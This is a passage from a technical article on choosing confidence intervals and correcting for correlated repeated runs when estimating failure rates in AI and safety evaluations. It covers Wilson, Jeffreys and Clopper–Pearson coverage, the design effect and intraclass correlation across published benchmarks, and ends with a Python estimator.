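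An interval with good two-sided coverage can have poor one-sided coverage, because too many misses on one side can offset too few on the other. This imbalance comes from skewness. When the true failure rate is low, failure counts have a long tail towards higher values, which a normal approximation ignores. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) argues that skewness can make good one-sided intervals even harder to construct than two-sided ones. Brown and colleagues find that most of the error in two-sided intervals comes instead from counts being whole numbers.

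For 200 runs at a true rate of 5%, the calculated chance that the Wald upper limit falls below the true rate is 6.2%, and the chance that the lower limit lies above it is 1.2%. For Jeffreys the figures are 2.6% and 2.4%, both close to the intended 2.5%. For Wilson they are 0.9% and 2.4%, so its upper limit is more conservative than necessary. At this rate, Clopper–Pearson intervals miss the true rate for the same counts as Wilson intervals, so their figures are the same.

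This is only one case, and the percentages oscillate as p and n change, but asymptotic theory supports the same conclusion. Ghosh argues for the Jeffreys prior because each of its limits has roughly the right coverage, and Brown and colleagues confirm in their reply that this holds for the binomial once the oscillation is averaged out. They believe it also holds for mid-P limits, but it does not hold for Wald, Wilson or likelihood-ratio limits. They decline to say whether everyone should require it of a two-sided interval, but suggest that it may be appropriate where people will read the limits separately.

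Safety evaluators often read the upper and lower limits separately, which favors Jeffreys when there are a few failures. The theory is less helpful at observed rates of zero or one. The ordinary Jeffreys upper limit for zero failures can fall below the true failure rate about 8% of the time, and safety claims often rest on a result of zero failures.

### Two simulations built for AI evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues repeated these comparisons with AI evaluations in mind. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 datasets in total. For every dataset, they calculated Wald, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson, bootstrap and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. They ran the experiment five times.

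Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval's coverage was also too low. Wilson and the Bayesian interval stayed close to the nominal level at all four sizes, and Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

The Bayesian result is less impressive than it looks because the simulation drew its true rates from a uniform distribution and the interval used a uniform prior. When the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior, a 95% credible interval must have 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried rates from distributions that favoured strong or weak models, and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the Wald interval, which is a much weaker result. They did not test the Jeffreys prior in the main experiment.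 Under a uniform distribution, only about one simulated model in 20 would have a failure rate below 5%, so average coverage is a poor guide to coverage on suites in which nearly every run passes.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) covers pass rates near 0 and 100% better. Its simulation used 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%, with samples of 15 to 100 items and one run per item. It generated 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The table gives the average coverage and the coverage in the worst combination, both in per cent, and the average interval width in percentage points.

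| Method | Average coverage | Minimum coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3 | 90.8 | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6 | 89.0 | 20.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6 | 95.0 | 23.0 |
| Wald | 82.6 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 82.5 | 16.6 | 18.3 |

The ordinary bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed results and takes the middle 95% of their pass rates as the interval. If all 15 runs passed, every new sample also contains 15 passes, so the interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. Even with 100 items, the bootstrap's average coverage was only 91.4%. Some guides recommend the bootstrap because it seems to assume very little, but Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100.

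Arawjo also took random subsets of real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value. Wilson intervals contained that value 95.8% of the time and Jeffreys intervals 95.6%. Bootstrap coverage was 91.0%, higher than in the synthetic data, possibly because fewer of the real scores were extreme. The coverage results give little reason to prefer Wilson or Jeffreys. Arawjo chooses Wilson for pass rates mainly because the accompanying software uses frequentist methods where it can.

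Arawjo's simulation found a minimum of 90.8% for Wilson, rather than 83.8%, because it tested no failure rates inside the dip. Its lowest failure rate was 2%, at which even 15 runs produce 0.3 failures on average, above the 0.1765 where the dip begins. The simulation did test a combination inside the Jeffreys dip, 50 runs at a failure rate of 5%, and the exact coverage of 88.5% there probably accounts for the simulated minimum of 89.0%. A reported minimum therefore applies only to the rates tested, and the exact calculation is the better guide for a model that fails once in several hundred runs.

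### Average coverage or a guarantee

Evaluators who accept average coverage of 95% can use Wilson or Jeffreys. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, note that the traditional definition of a confidence interval requires coverage of at least the nominal level at every possible true rate. Clopper–Pearson meets that definition at the 95% level, but Wilson and Jeffreys do not.

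The commentators on Brown and colleagues' 2001 paper disagreed about how much it matters if coverage falls below the stated level. George Casella objected to using intervals that do not maintain their stated confidence. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that coverage above 95% is a smaller fault than coverage below it, and asked how much harm the supposed wastefulness of exact methods does. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a claim of 95% coverage normally means "close to 95%", and that guaranteeing at least 95% makes intervals longer.

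*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra length of exact intervals and the extra trials needed to offset it. In Arawjo's results for small evaluations, exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals were on average about 10% wider than Wilson intervals and 14% wider than Jeffreys intervals. Since width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, an evaluator would need about a fifth more runs to bring Clopper–Pearson down to Wilson's width. Those runs may take a lot of compute if each is a long agent task, but they take little if each is a single prompt.

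Some intervals guarantee the same coverage as Clopper–Pearson but are shorter. Agresti and Min explain that a single two-sided test with a total error of 5% leads to less conservative intervals than Clopper–Pearson's two one-sided tests. Corcoran and Mehta compared one such interval, Blyth–Still–Casella, with Wilson and Jeffreys for 25 trials. When the true rate was below 10% or above 90%, Blyth–Still–Casella was shorter on average than Wilson, and Jeffreys was shorter still. Brown and colleagues replied that elsewhere the guaranteed intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than Wilson or Jeffreys, a difference they did not consider negligible.

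For safety work, however, Clopper–Pearson has an advantage over these refinements because it limits the error on each side separately. Its upper limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being below the true failure rate, whereas that chance may be higher with a method that controls only the total error. Clopper–Pearson therefore makes sense when a rule fixed in advance depends on the upper limit, for example when a developer may release a model only if that limit is below 5%. Good average coverage is not enough there, because the decision concerns one model, whose unknown failure rate could be one at which coverage dips below 95%. For routine reporting of many results, where nobody acts on a single limit, Wilson or modified Jeffreys gives narrower intervals with coverage close to 95%.

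Clopper–Pearson's guarantee holds only if the runs are independent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, only a method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

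## Repeated runs of the same items

If every item has the same failure rate, the binomial formula correctly gives how much the pooled rate would vary, whether the evaluator reruns the same items or writes new ones. If failure rates differ between items, the formula overstates the variation between reruns of the same items. It also understates the variation between suites with new items if each item is run several times.

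### Two true rates

Suppose item i would fail in a share pᵢ of an endless series of runs. The *fixed-suite rate* is the average of pᵢ over the J items in the suite. The *wider-population rate* is the average of pᵢ over all items of the kind the suite samples, including items not yet written. The pooled rate x/n is an unbiased estimate of the fixed-suite rate and, if the items are a random sample, of the wider-population rate too. Its margin of error depends on which of the two rates the evaluator wants to estimate.

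NIST formalized this distinction for pass rates in its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, which calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. To show the difference, NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). A chart in *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, compares several intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The simplest is based on the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. That interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the questions in the benchmark without differing significantly on questions of that kind in general.

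Researchers disagree about which rate people usually need. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats the fixed-suite rate as the target for reporting results on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed bank of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks this rate is rarely enough. Wang makes exceptions when the specific questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems.

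In one of Wang's examples, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each model's answers never change between runs. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would give the same scores, so the second model is certainly better on these questions. But on a fresh set of 100 questions, each score would have a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better at such questions in general. Ye's target is suited to comparing the models on these particular questions, and Wang's to comparing their ability on questions of this kind.

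Safety evaluators make both kinds of claim. If a developer retrains a model to remove failures that a suite exposed, the fixed-suite rate shows whether the retraining worked on those items. A statement such as "this model cheats in 5% of agent tasks" is about tasks in general, so it needs the wider-population rate, and rerunning the suite cannot supply the margin of error for that rate. Some evaluators run a whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the totals, but Wang points out that this measures only the randomness of the model's answers. It leaves out the variation due to the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones.

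### The intraclass correlation

Both variances depend on how much the items differ. Take one run of one randomly chosen item. It fails with probability p, the wider-population rate, so its variance is p(1 − p) however unequal the items are. That variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] + Var(pᵢ)

Here E means the average over items. The term E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] is the variation between runs of the same item, and Var(pᵢ) is the variation between items. The first equals p − E[pᵢ²] and the second equals E[pᵢ²] − p², so their sum is p − p². This is a case of the law of total variance, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies to language model benchmarks in the same way.

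The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the total that comes from differences between items:

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p))

The variance between items is then ρp(1 − p), and the variance between runs of the same item is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). ρ is also the correlation between two runs of the same item, which is where its name comes from. If one run of an item fails, the chance that another run fails is p + ρ(1 − p).

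Populations of items with the same average failure rate of 5% can have any ρ from 0 to 1. If every item fails 5% of the time, ρ is 0, and an item that has failed once is no more likely than any other to fail again. If a tenth of the items fail half the time and the rest never fail, ρ is 0.47, and an item that has failed once has a 50% chance of failing again. If 5% of the items always fail and the rest never do, ρ is 1. Moderate differences between items barely raise ρ when failures are rare. If the items' failure rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, for example, ρ is only about 0.02. A large ρ at a low failure rate means that a few items account for most of the failures.

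### The variance for the same items

With the items held fixed, the only randomness is in the runs. The number of failures on item i is binomial with m runs and probability pᵢ, so its variance is m·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the runs are independent once the items are fixed, the variances add up across items. The pooled rate is the total count divided by Jm, so its variance is

m · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (Jm)² = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (Jm)

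The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variation between runs of the same item, which gives

**variance for the fixed suite = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / (Jm)**

This is exact if p and ρ describe the J items in the suite. If they describe the wider population, it is the average over all suites one could have drawn.

The pooled binomial formula omits the factor 1 − ρ, so the standard error it gives is too large whenever pass rates differ between items. Ye gives the extreme case, a benchmark on which the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. The pooled rate is exactly 50% in every repetition, so its true standard error is zero, but the binomial formula gives 3.5 percentage points for 200 runs.

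Among all sets of independent trials with the same average probability, the variance of the total is largest when every trial has the same probability. This was already well known when Hoeffding (1956) added a stronger result in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. For any two whole numbers with the expected count between them, the count is least likely to fall in that range when all trials have the same probability. The binomial model is therefore close to a worst case for the fixed-suite rate. An interval that contains the true rate for a range of counts around the expected one covers at least as often with unequal items as with equal ones.

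The result does not apply in the dip in the Wilson interval's coverage near a failure rate of zero, where the interval contains the true rate only if no run fails. There, unequal failure rates across items slightly lower coverage. In a suite of 20 items with ten runs each, putting all the risk in one item lowers it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, proved that the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval covers the average of unequal probabilities at least 95% of the time. The one-sided limits can fall slightly short of their nominal coverage. Several earlier papers were wrong about this, apparently because of an unclear remark by Hoeffding. For failure rates, the one-sided lower limit is slightly too high after exactly one failure, and coverage at the 95% level can fall to about 94.9%. The upper limit,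 which matters more for safety, needs correcting only if all runs but one fail.

All of this assumes the runs are independent once the items are fixed. If a provider caches answers or changes the model during the evaluation, runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the item, and the fixed-suite variance can be larger than the formula gives.

### The variance for new items

When the items are also random, it helps to start with the observed failure rate on a single item. Its variance has one part from the choice of item, which is ρp(1 − p), and another from the m runs, which is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/m. The sum is

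p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

The pooled rate is the average of J such item rates. If the evaluator draws the items independently, the variance of the average is the variance for one item divided by J:

**variance for the wider population = p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (Jm)**

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, the true variance divided by the binomial variance. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Survey teams often interview several people in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, much as runs of the same item do. If the number of runs differs between items, Anglin suggests using the average for m.

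The *effective sample size* is the total number of runs divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent trials that would give as much information about the wider-population rate. The table shows results for 20 items, ten runs per item and a failure rate of 5%. The pooled standard error is 1.5 percentage points in every row.

| ρ | Standard error, same items | Standard error, new items | Design effect | Effective sample size |
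|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 20 |

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 nearly halves the effective sample size for new items, though it hardly changes the standard error for the same items, because the design effect multiplies ρ by the number of additional runs per item. The binomial formula treats each run as an independent trial, so more runs per item make the pooled interval misleadingly narrow. Miller warns against pooling all the answers in this way.

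In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems and calculated a Wilson interval for each model from its 495 pooled runs. To account for new problems, the median model's interval had to be 2.05 times as wide as the pooled one. For the same 99 problems, the pooled interval was 1.96 times as wide as necessary. When they ranked the models by pass rate and used intervals that allow for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate.

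They then simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models, with the spread of item rates matched to the real results. The pooled 95% Wilson interval contained the wider-population rate in 60% to 72% of datasets and the fixed-suite rate in more than 99%. Coverage errors this large occur only when repeated runs of the same item agree strongly, and coding problems may differ from safety scenarios in this respect. The Jeffreys interval would do no better, because it also uses only the pooled counts.

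### One run per item

With one run per item (m = 1), the design effect is 1 for any ρ, so the binomial formula is exact for the wider population. Before the evaluator draws the items, every run has the same chance p of failing, even if the items differ in difficulty, and no two runs share an item. The number of failures in J runs is therefore exactly binomial, and the previous section's results on Wilson and Jeffreys coverage still apply.

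The evaluator does, however, need to draw the items independently. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, or ask several questions about one text, and such items tend to pass or fail together just as repeated runs do. Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 after grouping them by passage. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the design effect to families of safety prompts. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

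A single run per item also gives no information about how often a second run would agree with the first, so the evaluator cannot estimate ρ or the standard error for the fixed suite. The binomial interval is still safe for the fixed suite, by Hoeffding's result, but it may be much wider than necessary.

### The ceiling on extra runs

Extra runs do improve the estimate of the wider-population rate, but only up to a point. The effective sample size can be written as

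Jm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = J / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the effective sample size approaches J/ρ. An item therefore never counts for more than 1/ρ independent trials, however many runs the evaluator adds. With 20 items and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 40. Ten runs per item already give an effective sample size of 36, and increasing this to a hundred runs per item takes 1,800 more runs but raises it only to 39.6. Keeping ten runs per item and writing 20 more items would take 200 more runs and raise it to 73.

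Miller considers a case where item pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so ρ is 1/3. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. Unlimited runs would cut it by two-thirds, which matches the ceiling of three effective trials per item.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get more consistent answers and avoid repeated runs, because this can turn variation between runs into variation between items. In Miller's example, items with a pass rate above 50% always pass at temperature zero, and items below 50% always fail. Then ρ rises from 1/3 to 1, and the variance that remains after unlimited runs triples. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average pass rate, and the evaluator would then be measuring a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

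The best number of runs depends on what a new item costs. Zhou and colleagues minimise the variance for a fixed budget and arrive at a formula that, in terms of ρ, is

m = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a new item) / (cost of one run) )

If ρ is 0.5 and writing an item costs as much as 100 runs, the evaluator should run each item ten times. If ρ is 0.8, five runs are enough. When new items cost almost nothing, a single run of each is best for precision, although the evaluator then cannot estimate ρ. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs per item were enough for a rough estimate of ρ. A safety suite with only a few failures will probably need more runs.

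The ceiling applies only to the pass rate for the wider population of items. For the fixed suite, the variance keeps falling in proportion to 1/m, so an evaluator who cares only about these items can make the estimate as precise as the budget allows.

### Standard errors for patterns A and B

In the running example, 20 items have 10 runs each, and 10 of the 200 runs fail. The pooled standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 1.5 percentage points. In pattern A, 10 items fail once each, and in pattern B, one item fails all 10 of its runs.

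For pattern A, the pooled figure is about right for both rates. The evaluator can estimate the variation between runs of one item by multiplying p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) by m/(m − 1), which corrects for the small number of runs, and averaging the result over the items. This gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the fixed suite. For the wider population, dividing the standard deviation of the 20 item rates, 5.1 points, by √20 gives a standard error of 1.1 points.

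That is lower than the pooled figure because the failures are more evenly spread than chance would normally make them. If every item had a true rate of 5%, one or two of the 20 would usually fail at least twice. The resulting estimate of ρ is about −0.05, but the true ρ can't be negative if each item has its own fixed rate and the runs are independent. It is therefore sensible to set ρ to zero and keep the pooled figure of 1.5 points. The items may still differ, but a modest difference would not change the standard error much. If ten items had a true rate of 10% and the other ten never failed, ρ would be 0.05 and the standard error for new items would be 1.9 points.

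For pattern B, the two standard errors are far apart. One item has a rate of 100% and the rest have 0%, so the standard deviation of the item rates is 22 points, and dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 5 points for the wider population. The estimate of ρ is 1, the design effect is 10, and the effective sample size is 20, so the 200 runs provide no more information about new items than one run of each item would have. The 5-point figure is also rough, because it depends heavily on one bad item that another suite might not contain.

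For the fixed suite, the same calculation gives a standard error of zero. Each item had the same result on every run, so its estimated variation between runs is zero. Taken literally, this means that the model's failure rate on these items is exactly 5%.

That zero is an artefact of having only ten runs per item. An item with a true failure rate of 90% fails all ten runs 35% of the time, and an item with a true rate of 5% passes all ten 60% of the time. Ye likewise notes that a model may have a small but positive success rate on a problem it never solves in the recorded runs. Suppose the bad item fails 95% of the time and each of the other 19 fails 1% of the time. Pattern B would then appear in about 9% of repetitions. The fixed-suite rate would be 5.7%, and the standard error of the pooled rate would be 0.8 points.

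The Wald interval has the same fault, since its width is zero when all runs agree, but here the fault occurs in every item separately. For the fixed suite, the evaluator can use the pooled standard error of 1.5 points as a cautious substitute until a better interval is available. That figure is too small for new items, for which the standard error is more than three times as large.

### When the suite is not a random sample

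The formula for the wider population treats the items as random draws, but few suites are random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review for which 29 experts examined 445 articles about benchmarks, found that only 7.0% of the articles relied entirely on random sampling to choose items. Another 12.3% used only readily available datasets, and a further 27.0% used them in part. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems on LeetCode and concede that treating these as a sample from a larger population is an idealisation. Safety suites may be further from random, since their developers often look for scenarios likely to make a model fail.

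Arguably, only the fixed-suite rate is meaningful. No list exists of all possible cheating scenarios, so there may be no definite wider-population rate to estimate. If the suite's developers kept the scenarios that earlier models failed, the pooled rate may also be far from the rate on ordinary tasks, and no standard error accounts for that bias.

This is a good reason to be careful about what population a result describes, but it does not justify the pooled interval. An evaluator who accepts the objection should report the pass rate for the fixed suite, for which the pooled interval is too wide, and make no claim about other items. Few reports stop there, and few readers would want them to, because people rarely care about 20 particular scenarios. Once anyone generalises, the choice of items is a source of error, and the differences between the items in the suite are the best available evidence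 of how large that error is.

The calculation is easier to defend for a narrower population, such as the items the same team would write if asked for another 20 to the same brief. The existing items are not a random sample of that population either, but they are a reasonable substitute for one if the team wrote them separately and did not select them by their results. The formula may overstate the error if the team deliberately spread the items over different kinds of task, because another suite with the same spread would vary less than a random one. It may understate the error if many items share a template.

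Kaur notes that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment without a further assumption about how the test prompts relate to those users send. In principle, the model could fail on a kind of request that is very rare in the test but very common in use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity measure, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

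For pattern B, an evaluator could therefore report a failure rate of 5%, with a standard error of at most about 1.5 percentage points for these 20 scenarios and about 5 percentage points for new scenarios written to the same brief. A claim about deployment would need separate evidence that the brief resembles what users and attackers do.

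## How strongly repeated runs agree in practice

In published evaluations of language models, the intraclass correlation ρ ranges from below 0.1 to almost 1. With ten runs per item, the design effect could therefore range from under 2 to almost 10, so a value from another benchmark is a poor guide. Most of the measurements come from question answering and agent tasks, and few come from safety suites.

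### Measurements on repeated items

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. With runs grouped by question, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, where 1,664 runs gave about as much information as 83 independent ones.

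Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high ρ as good because it means an agent behaves consistently, but it also means that extra runs add little to an estimate of the wider-population rate. They give the pooled binomial formula for the standard error, but their reported intervals don't follow it. For GPT-4o's 22.7% on the easiest GAIA questions, the formula gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points, while the reported margin is 8.7, which matches the spread of the question averages.

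Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt each of 500 software problems ten times in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They don't report ρ, but it can be estimated roughly from their results. With the problems fixed, the pass rate for one round of all 500 has variance p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/500. The model Devstral-2 passed 63.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between rounds, which implies a ρ of about 0.7. For DeepSWE-preview, at 34.4% and 1.5 points, ρ is about 0.5. These estimates are imprecise because each standard deviation comes from only ten rounds, but other results also suggest strong agreement. DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of the problems five times out of five, compared with the 0.5% expected if every problem had the same pass rate.

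Zhou and colleagues needed to widen their intervals 2.05-fold for new LeetCode problems, which implies a design effect of about 4.2. With five runs per problem, that corresponds to a still higher ρ of about 0.8.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reported the highest values in *GYROval*. They gave 20 models 225 short dilemmas, each with two acceptable options. They set the temperature to zero and ran each dilemma 30 times with most models. ρ ranged from 0.748 to 1.000, with a median of 0.985. A model's 6,750 answers typically provided about as much information as 227 independent answers, so counting every answer separately would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

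At the other extreme, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer from notes they wrote themselves, in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. With ten runs on each of 36 facts, ρ was 0.077 and the design effect was 1.69. The first few steps largely determined whether false notes took over, which may be why runs on the same fact agreed so little.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, tested whether chatbots with web search recommend a particular estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker by name. Four models each answered 120 prompts five times. Across the 20 answers per prompt, ρ was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90. The models' naming rates ranged from 9% to 38%, and these differences count as disagreement within a prompt, so ρ for a single model is probably higher. The design effect varied by market, from 2.31 in Poland to 8.86 in the Baltic states.

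The nearest evidence for safety is *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model refused 83.1% of the time, and 68% of the prompts got the same verdict all 20 times. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, only about 2.5% would have gotten the same verdict every time. The study reports flip rates instead of ρ, but if we count anything short of refusal as a failure and assume that the prompts' failure rates follow a Beta distribution, the 68% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.65.

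| Evaluation | Source | Items × runs | ρ | Design effect | Total runs | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, self-written notes | Chen and colleagues | 36 × 10 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 360 | 213 |
| Naming a professional, four models | Żatuchin | 120 × 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 2,400 | 407 |
| Hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o | Mustahsan and colleagues | 26 × 64 | 0.30 | 20 | 1,664 | 83 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | Mustahsan and colleagues | 50 × 64 | 0.50 | 32 | 3,200 | 99 |
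| Harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B | *The Instability of Safety* | 876 × 20 | about 0.65 | 13 | 17,520 | about 1,300 |
| Coding, Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 × 10 | about 0.7 | 7.3 | 5,000 | about 700 |
| Easiest GAIA questions, GPT-5 | Mustahsan and colleagues | 53 × 64 | 0.77 | 50 | 3,392 | 68 |
| LeetCode, median model | Zhou and colleagues | 99 × 5 | about 0.8 | 4.2 | 495 | about 120 |
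| Dilemmas, median model | Didenko and colleagues | 225 × 30 | 0.985 | 30 | 6,750 | about 230 |

The design effect grows with the number of runs per item, so the rows aren't directly comparable. With ten runs per question instead of 64, the GAIA design effects would be 3.7 and 8.0.

### What raises and lowers the correlation

Capability benchmarks often have a high ρ because they mix problems well within a model's reach with problems far beyond it.

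In a safety suite where failures are rare, the worst item sets a limit on ρ. If no item fails more than a share c of the time, the average of pᵢ² is at most c·p, and the definition of ρ gives

ρ ≤ (c − p) / (1 − p) ≤ c

If the worst item in a suite truly fails 20% of the time, ρ for that suite's items is at most 0.2, and the design effect with ten runs per item is at most 2.8. An evaluator can therefore start with the highest observed failure rate of any item, but that rate is only an estimate, and another suite might contain an item that fails more often.

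Runs usually agree less at higher sampling temperatures. Across several models, *The Instability of Safety* found that the share of prompts whose verdict flipped between runs at the same temperature rose from 5.1% to 23.6% as the temperature increased.

Setting the temperature to zero does less to make repeated runs agree on long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it never reduced the spread between rounds. For DeepSWE-preview with one of the two agent programs, it only moved the median position of the first difference between two runs from the 5th token (a word or part of a word) to the 56th. In one example at temperature zero, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched the whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

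Repeated runs agree more often when the answer is short. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 temperature-zero runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, but the models in their own study nearly always chose the same option. Differences in wording matter less when the outcome is a single choice than when each step depends on the one before.

Runs of a long agent task can diverge at many points. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one agent's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, although the software started from the same state each time. But on an expense-claim task, another model scored 0.10 in all three runs. A suite of long tasks won't necessarily have a low ρ, because differences in difficulty between tasks can outweigh the randomness between runs, as they seem to in the coding results.

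Caching can raise ρ to 1, because ten runs may be ten copies of one stored answer. Identical transcripts of a long task are a warning sign of caching.

An inconsistent grader instead adds disagreement between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* found that 32% of prompts flipped with one model as the judge and 27.3% with another. Asking the same grader repeatedly helps little, since ten repeated ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025).

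### Similar items from one template

The correlation between items built from the same template is separate from the correlation between repeated runs. In the design effect for items that share a template, m is the number of items per template.

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment, about 44 per rule. They report an average ρ of 0.896 within rules, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130 questions.

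These figures conflict with their other results. If ρ were 0.9, a model would usually get all of a rule's questions right or all of them wrong, but this happened in only 7.3% of rule-model pairs. Their intervals clustered by rule are 3.2 times as wide as those that treat questions as independent, which implies a design effect of about 10 and a ρ of about 0.2. The spread of accuracy between rules gives a similar value. The reported 0.896 is probably the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which is close to 0.9 when ρ for single questions is about 0.2. The effective sample is then about 500, about a tenth of the actual sample, because even a modest correlation has a large effect with 44 questions per rule.

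Miller's figures for the DROP reading test imply a stronger correlation, about 0.5, between questions on the same passage.

A suite can have repeated runs of the same item and several items from the same template. Suppose its 20 items come from four templates and the evaluator runs each item ten times. Grouping the 200 runs by item corrects for the repeated runs but still treats the five items from each template as independent. For a claim about new templates, the evaluator should group by template, which leaves only four groups.

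### Estimating ρ from a table of items and runs

The standard estimator comes from one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between items with the variation within them. Let p̂ᵢ be the observed failure rate of item i and p̂ the pooled rate. With m runs of each of J items, calculate

B = m · Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / (J − 1)

W = m · Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (J(m − 1))

On average, W equals the variance between runs of one item, and B equals that variance plus m times the variance between items. So (B − W)/m estimates the variance between items, and dividing it by the estimated total variance gives

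**ρ̂ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)**

Suppose that one of 20 items fails six of its ten runs, four items fail once each and the rest never fail. This is again 10 failures in 200 runs. B is 0.184, W is 0.033 and ρ̂ is 0.31, so the design effect is 3.8 and the effective sample size is 53. In Python:

```python
def icc(failures, m):
    J = len(failures)
    rates = [x / m for x in failures]
    p = sum(rates) / J
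    B = m * sum((r - p) ** 2 for r in rates) / (J - 1)
    W = m * sum(r * (1 - r) for r in rates) / (J * (m - 1))
    return (B - W) / (B + (m - 1) * W)

print(icc([6, 1, 1, 1, 1] + [0] * 15, 10))
```

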